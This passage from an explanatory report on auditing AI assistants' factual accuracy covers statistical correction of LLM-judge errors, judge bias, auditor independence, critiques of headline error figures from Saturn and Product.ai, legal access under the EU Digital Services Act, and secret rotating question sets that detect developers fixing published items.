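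The judge's test results are hard to reconcile with these low rates. The test set held about 300 claims, 20% of them unsupported. The researchers chose that share because a random sample would have contained too few false claims to measure how many the judge caught. The published averages imply that the judge caught about 77% of the false claims but also wrongly flagged about 27% of the true ones. At those rates, it should have flagged more than a quarter of all claims in the main test, yet it flagged less than 5% for every model. Either the test claims were much harder than ordinary ones, or the judge worked differently in the two settings.

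Some of the judge's apparent mistakes were actually mistakes by the experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had flagged and the experts had passed, and found that 60% of the flags were correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. One correctly flagged claim stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. But this review, like the EBU's check of its journalists' ratings, covered only flagged items, so it could not reveal errors that both the judge and the experts had missed.

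### News summaries in AI browsers

Checking is easier when the evidence is a single document. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the built-in summary functions of three web browsers. In February and March 2026, their software opened 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in each browser and requested a summary, much as a reader would. GPT-5.5 then split the summaries into sentences and compared each sentence with the article.

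| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (Copilot) | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome (Gemini) | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, but Comet produced many more summaries without a fault. This could happen if Edge's summaries were longer or its errors were spread more evenly across summaries.

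Xia and colleagues conclude that AI summaries are more accurate than the BBC and EBU audits suggested. Part of the difference comes from counting errors by sentence rather than by whole answer. Nearly three quarters of the summaries had at least one unsupported sentence, which is not far from the 81% of answers in which the EBU's journalists found some issue. The browsers also had an easier task because they didn't need to find the right article before summarizing it.

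The judge measured faithfulness to the article rather than truth, so it marked some accurate sentences as faulty. One article gave a chapter title as the title of Anthony Fauci's book, and the judge counted the summary's correct title as a contradiction. It labeled other sentences unverifiable only because they added accurate background. When a researcher examined 163 faulty sentences by hand, the most common problem was attribution, as when a summary merged two people's statements and credited both people with all of it. Only nine of the sentences were pure invention, but each came from a different summary, so one in ten of the 90 summaries contained something made up.

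To validate the judge, two people independently labelled 269 sentences and agreed on 87% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. After they settled their differences, one of them labelled another 611 alone. The judge's labels matched the human ones for 94% of all 880 sentences, compared with about 81% for a judge that called every sentence supported. The judge matched the human labels more often than the two people matched each other, but this doesn't make it more reliable than a person, because most of the labels came from one coder and the judge may simply be about as strict as that coder.

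### How a judge's errors bias the result

An AI judge can overstate a low error rate, just as the human coders did when they caught 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 5% of correct ones. A judge with the same error rates has a *sensitivity* of 80%, the share of wrong answers it flags, and a *specificity* of 95%, the share of correct answers it passes. If 5% of answers are wrong, the measured error rate will be 8.75% (0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%).

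An auditor who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can reverse this with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on how common errors are. The same judge would report an error rate of 5.75% if the true rate were 1%, exactly 20% if it were 20%, and 35% if it were 40%.

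In practice the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label some of the answers, and this adds uncertainty. If *R* is the reported rate among *n* answers, *E* the corrected rate, *s*₁ the sensitivity estimated from *m*₁ wrong answers and *s*₀ the specificity estimated from *m*₀ correct ones, the variance of *E* is approximately

[*R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + (1 − *E*)² *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + *E*² *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)².

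When errors are rare, the middle term dominates, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing exactly how often the judge flags correct answers. Suppose the judge above grades 10,000 answers and people label a random 200 of them. The results would be roughly as follows:

| Method | Expected result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reported rate, uncorrected | 8.75% | ±0.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5% | ±4.3 points |
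| Human labels for the 200 answers, ignoring the judge | 5% | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 5% | ±2.5 points |

The uncorrected rate has by far the smallest margin of error, but the true value lies well outside it. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes the bias but is less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they examined there was accurate enough to make the corrected result more precise than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

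Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. In the version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes, the estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample).

If the judge flags a larger share of all the answers than of the sample, the sample probably has slightly fewer errors than is typical, so the formula raises the estimate. The auditor chooses λ to minimize the estimate's variance, which gives about 0.45 here. Suppose people found errors in 4% of the sample, and the judge flagged 8% of the sample and 8.75% of all the answers. The estimate would be 4% + 0.45 × (8.75% − 8%), or about 4.3%.

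Using this judge helps as much as labelling about 300 answers by hand instead of 200. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would shrink the margin to about ±1.5 points. An auditor who can collect only a few hundred human labels should therefore find out how good the judge is before relying on it to save work.

### Choosing answers for validation

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the audited ones. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula, by contrast, works even if the validation set has a different share of wrong answers than the audited answers, so an auditor can add known errors to estimate the judge's sensitivity more precisely. But the judge must catch those errors as often as it catches ordinary ones. If the auditor adds obvious mistakes, the estimated sensitivity will be too high and the corrected error rate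 will be too low.

NewsBench shows how badly a mismatch can distort the correction, since a specificity of 73% and a reported false-claim rate of 4.3% would give Claude a corrected rate of about −45%. The corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated share of correct items that the judge flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a specificity of 96.8%, so reported rates below 3.2% produce negative results, which the researchers set to zero. An accurate assistant's error rate could easily be below 3.2%.

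Too few labels can cause the same failure. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which studies whether models recommend items that exist in a catalogue, estimated specificity for one catalogue from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. Correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

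When auditors compare assistants, they also need to validate the judge separately for each one. Suppose two assistants are both wrong 10% of the time, but the judge catches 80% of the first one's errors and 60% of the second's. If the auditors use 80% to correct both error rates, they will get 10% for the first and 7.3% for the second, and wrongly conclude that the second is more accurate.

Fiedler found that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on which model's answers it grades. He measured accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3's. The gap was much smaller on mathematics questions. In one comparison, applying the same correction for judge error to both models gave a confident result in favor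 of the wrong model.

### Judges that grade related models

A judge might favour answers from its own developer's models, perhaps because they share its style or its mistaken beliefs. This is a concern for NewsBench because its claim judge runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest false-claim rate of the four models. But the bias would have to be strong to explain GPT-5.5's whole lead. If GPT-5.5 made as many false claims as Gemini and all the flags were correct, the judge would have caught GPT-5.5's errors only about 28% as often as Gemini's. A smaller bias would be enough if many of the flags were false alarms that the judge raised less often for familiar phrasing. Wilde and colleagues tested the judge on answers from several developers' models but published only the combined results, so readers can't check whether it favours its own developer's models.

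There is also some evidence against favouritism, though it is thin. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models and was slightly stricter with that model's output, but the difference amounts to one item out of only 14 from that model. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 was worse at judging its predecessor Gemma 3 than at judging Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, an unrelated model, had the same difficulty, so the cause was probably something about Gemma 3's answers rather than its relation to the judge.

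The best safeguard is to have people label a sample of each assistant's claims without knowing which assistant made them, and to publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each assistant. Using a second judge from another developer is cheaper, but both judges may have learned the same falsehoods from similar training data.

### People helped by an AI fact-checker

People and AI judges can also share the work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which careful human raters had already labelled. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without special fact-checking training were right about 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

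The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

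Jain and colleagues then showed workers different parts of the fact-checker's output. Workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided workers when the verdict was right, but worse when it was wrong. This *over-reliance* cancelled out most of the benefit. Search results and quoted evidence, without reasoning or a verdict, worked best. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. With this help and a majority vote on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

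In a later round, when the workers had more practice, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time. Evidence no longer helped the workers, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Professional fact-checkers might therefore gain little from such help, though the study did not test them.

Over-reliance on the judge is a particular danger when people are validating it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict. The judge then appears more accurate than it is, and any correction based on those labels will be too small. Coders who produce validation labels should see the claim and the evidence but not the verdict.

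Sending only low-confidence claims to people also leaves the judge's confident mistakes uncorrected. In Jain and colleagues' best arrangement, the fact-checker alone decided 1,638 of the sentences and was wrong about roughly 125 of them, which is about three quarters of all the remaining errors. An auditor who divides the work this way should also have people check a random sample of the claims the judge was confident about.

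## Independence, access and legal powers of auditors

Coders, experts and AI judges all cost money, and most of the organisations that pay for accuracy audits have a stake in the results. Readers therefore have reason to check the choices that could have biased the results, though a funder's stake doesn't by itself make them wrong.

### What auditors stand to gain

Public broadcasters fund the EBU, and they want more say over how AI companies use their journalism. Advanced Television reports that at a United Nations event in July 2026, the EBU asked for national AI rules to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor". The BBC cited its own audit when it threatened Perplexity with legal action in June 2025 over the use of BBC articles. Hiding the assistants' names stops journalists from favouring one company, but they could still be harsh on all of them. To guard against that, the broadcasters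 could have people from outside the news industry recode a random sample of the answers.

NewsGuard has licensed its data to Microsoft, whose Copilot is one of the assistants it has tested. Whatever its reasons, NewsGuard protects any customer that did badly by publishing only an average score. It says it may start to identify individual scores as the products become more widely used. It would also help if NewsGuard listed which of the tested companies are its customers.

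Evaluation start-ups need clients, and finding that every leading chatbot fails helps attract them. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, a venture-funded start-up that Campbell Brown, formerly Facebook's head of news partnerships, founded to evaluate AI models. The study found that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and that nearly 36% had at least one factual error. The number of questions, the month and the four developers match NewsBench, so this is probably the same study. NewsBench's judge labelled fewer than 5% of each model's claims false. All three figures can be right, but the 90% figure is the most useful to a company that sells evaluations. The NewsBench paper reports how well its experts agreed, including where agreement was poor, which is the right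 safeguard.

Full Fact is a charity, but it has taken money from technology companies. Meta has paid it to check posts on Facebook, and Google was a major funder until it ended its support in 2025, the year before Full Fact reported errors by Gemini. There is no sign that these funding ties affected the results. The charity's best protection is that it published its questions and benchmark answers, so anyone can check them for bias.

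Full Fact argues that AI companies should not evaluate their own systems. It cites the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC there was broad agreement that outside auditors should have access to the companies' systems. Developers have the best access but also the strongest interest in a good score. Their tests are still useful if others can rerun them, as when Google's researchers found the faults in OpenAI's SimpleQA.

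### The 57% and the 86%

Two alarming figures circulated in September 2026. The first, that AI chatbots get 57% of financial questions wrong, comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms. Advisers at those firms compete with free chatbots for the public's questions about money.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, and left one retired model out of the headline result. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

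A standard that requires every item to be right turns small gaps into many failures. If an answer needs eight items and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it will pass 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time, the same as Saturn's average pass rate.

Omissions do seem to have been the main problem. Of the failures, 37.1% were incomplete in ways that no other category covered, and another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% and outdated guidance 2.3%. If each failed answer has one label, then about 32% of all answers failed because something was missing, about 5% because of an invented or outdated rule, and the remaining 21% for other reasons. So by Saturn's own labels, between about 5% and 25% of answers failed for saying something false. Saturn was right to count omissions, because a missing tax deadline can cost someone as much as a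 wrong one, but it is misleading to call all the failed answers "wrong".

The comparisons within the test are more informative than the 57% figure. The pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%.

Saturn has published a summary of *Artificial Authority* (2026), but the full report is behind a form that asks for a name, email address and company. In the summary, Saturn also asks whether to shift from "excessive regulation" of advice to guardrails on AI, so it has a policy interest as well as a commercial one. To challenge the 57% figure, a reader would need the 121 questions, the list of required items for each and the marked answers.

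In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions and published its methodology in the notes to its press release. In a separate test of personal finance answers, it chose 15 questions from search trends and based its marking partly on HELM, Stanford University's framework for testing language models. Readers can see how Which? chose the questions, but it has an interest too, since its article presents the test as a contest between its journalists and the chatbots, next to an offer of money guidance for £49 a year.

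The second figure, 86%, comes from Product.ai, a start-up that checks claims about products. Its press release, *Demand.io Becomes Product.ai, Launching Axiomatic Intelligence as the Truth Layer for Commerce*, announces plans to sell verified product information to shops and makers of AI agents. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that Product.ai asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each, and collected 8,794 answers. The answers contained a repeatable factual conflict on 86% of the 220 questions.

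*Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time* (Cawley, 2026), published on the technology site Tech.co, presents the rate of conflict between answers as an error rate. One dissenting answer is enough to create a conflict, so the conflict rate rises with the number of services tested. If each of the eight versions independently had a 22% chance of getting a detail wrong, at least one would be wrong on 1 − 0.78⁸, or 86%, of the questions. The underlying study has a much better measure of error. Of 913 price answers that Product.ai could verify, 85% matched the current listed price, and the rest were off by a median of $300.

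Two answers can also conflict when neither is false. BeSeenByAI, which sells services to make websites more visible to AI, asked three assistants for the prices of various companies' products and checked all 38 conflicts by hand. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) gives the results:

| What caused the conflict | Cases |
|---|---|
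| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| Wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different company with the same name | 6 |
| Effectively the same price | 4 |
| The researchers' own data error | 1 |

Only 16 of the 38 involved a wrong price or company. Looking for disagreements between assistants is an easy way to find answers worth checking, but someone still has to check them.

### What outsiders can't see

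Even an auditor with no stake in the result lacks information that the companies hold.

| What the company knows | What the auditor can't tell without it | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| What people ask, and how often | How much each question should count | Donated conversations |
| Which model and instructions produced an answer | Whether a change in the error rate was due to an update | Dated answers to a fixed set of questions |
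| Which accounts are in an experiment | Whether the tested account is typical | Several unconnected accounts |
| What the assistant searched for and read | Whether the search or the model failed | Copies of the cited pages |

The substitutes can be weak. Suppose a company is testing a variant on 5% of its accounts that is wrong 20% of the time, while the other accounts get a version that is wrong 10% of the time. The error rate across all accounts is 10.5%. An auditor with one account will measure either 10% or 20%, and an auditor with 20 randomly assigned accounts still has a 36% chance of missing the variant.

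### Terms of service and a safe harbour

Companies also restrict how people may test their products. OpenAI's consumer terms have long forbidden users to extract answers automatically, and Anthropic's have forbidden access by bots or scripts, except through the developer interface or with permission. An auditor who wants thousands of answers from the app has to type the questions by hand, ask for permission, or risk losing the accounts and perhaps being sued.

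In 2021 AlgorithmWatch, which later tested Gemini before the German elections, shut down a study of Instagram after Facebook said the project broke the company's terms of service. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded what Instagram showed them.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. The legal commitment is not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing problems. The technical commitment is not to suspend their accounts, with an independent body helping to decide who qualifies so that the company couldn't simply turn away its critics. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

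Progress since then has been mostly voluntary. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI research from the law on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the obstacles came from other sources, such as the companies' terms. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research, which protects researchers only from the companies that adopt it. The statement may not help accuracy auditors much, since these reward programmes grew out of computer security. When OpenAI launched its programme in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers.

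### What regulators can compel

The European Union has the strongest powers over large assistants, under its Digital Services Act. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and Search Engine Journal puts ChatGPT search at about 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing.

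The designation may not cover everything ChatGPT does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the chat function does not always search the web. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not settled this. An answer from the model's memory could have a different legal status from an answer based on a search, even though the two look much the same to the user.

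OpenAI will need an independent audit every year. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) notes that the companies select their own auditors. The law limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result and excluding audit firms that sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous year. But these audits check whether a company has met its legal duties, so an auditor could conclude that OpenAI had assessed its election risks properly without finding out how often ChatGPT gives the wrong voting deadline.

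Access to data could be more useful. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Accuracy researchers could ask for a sample of real election questions or a log of when the product changed, which would fill two rows in the table above. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, so Saturn and Product.ai wouldn't qualify. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets.

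Article 40(12) gives a wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, access to data publicly accessible on the service. This works well for social media posts, but its meaning is less clear for an assistant, which writes most of its answers in private chats.

The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission can demand internal records that an outside auditor could not obtain by asking an assistant questions. In May 2024 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about the risks of Bing's generative AI features, including false answers, within ten days or face a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission demanded records from OpenAI, including complaints that ChatGPT had made false statements about people.

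EU data protection law deals with accuracy more directly, but only for personal data, so it doesn't cover a wrong drug dose or registration deadline. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data about identifiable people. In 2024 a task force of the EU's data protection authorities concluded that warning users about possible mistakes is not enough to satisfy this duty. In 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Data protection authorities can order a company to supply information or correct its data, and can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

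The new American state laws on frontier AI barely address factual accuracy. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a similar Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Those auditors will have no reason to check whether a chatbot answers everyday factual questions correctly, such as where to vote.

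### Secret questions and public evidence

Publishing an audit's questions lets others check them, but it also lets companies fix their assistants' answers to just those questions. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year, and a developer could correct the answers to its 22 published questions in an afternoon. People who ask those questions would benefit, but a later audit that reused them would show a big improvement even if the assistant had not improved on anything else.

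An auditor can detect this the same way it would detect leaked benchmark questions, by keeping most of the questions secret and publishing and replacing a portion after each round. Suppose an assistant gets 12% of the questions wrong in the first round, both among the 100 that are then published and among the 300 that stay secret. In the second round, it gets 3% of the published questions wrong and 11% of the secret ones. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the secret questions give the better estimate of how much the assistant has improved. The company still receives every question, but the auditor can make its questions harder to pick out by using ordinary accounts.

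Keeping the questions secret makes an audit harder for other researchers to check. NewsGuard gives researchers newer claims and prompts on request, which lets them run a similar test but not verify the original result. An auditor could instead let a second team see the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement and recode a sample of the answers. The auditor can also publish a cryptographic *hash* of the question file before the test. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. When the auditor later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the questions haven't changed.

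Preregistration limits the auditor's freedom to fit the analysis to the results. Before collecting any answers, the auditor files a dated plan with a public registry. The plan covers how the auditor will choose the questions, the unit of coding, the severity threshold, the treatment of abstentions and the main comparison. Without it, an auditor who wants a dramatic headline can choose the definitions after seeing the results. The EBU's 2,709 answers could have supported headline figures from 17% to 81%, depending on the definition. The auditor can still run other analyses, as long as the report labels them as additions to the plan.

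Readers of a published audit need the dated answers, the evidence for each verdict and each coder's original label. Some material has to stay private because donated conversations can identify their donors, and reprinting a false accusation about a real person spreads it further. An auditor may therefore have to remove names or give outside researchers controlled access to this material.

Auditors should show companies the alleged errors before publishing them. Anthropic's objection about the developer interface and OpenAI's about links in place of images both concerned facts that the auditors could have settled before publishing. A reasonable procedure is to wait until data collection ends, send each company its failed answers with the times and settings, and allow perhaps ten working days for a reply. The auditor then corrects any mistakes and publishes the company's response, but keeps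 control of the conclusions.

Showing errors to the company so it can dispute them uses up some secret questions, which the auditor should replace in the next round. The company may also fix the answers during the ten days and then say it can't reproduce the errors. Dated screen recordings protect the auditor against that.
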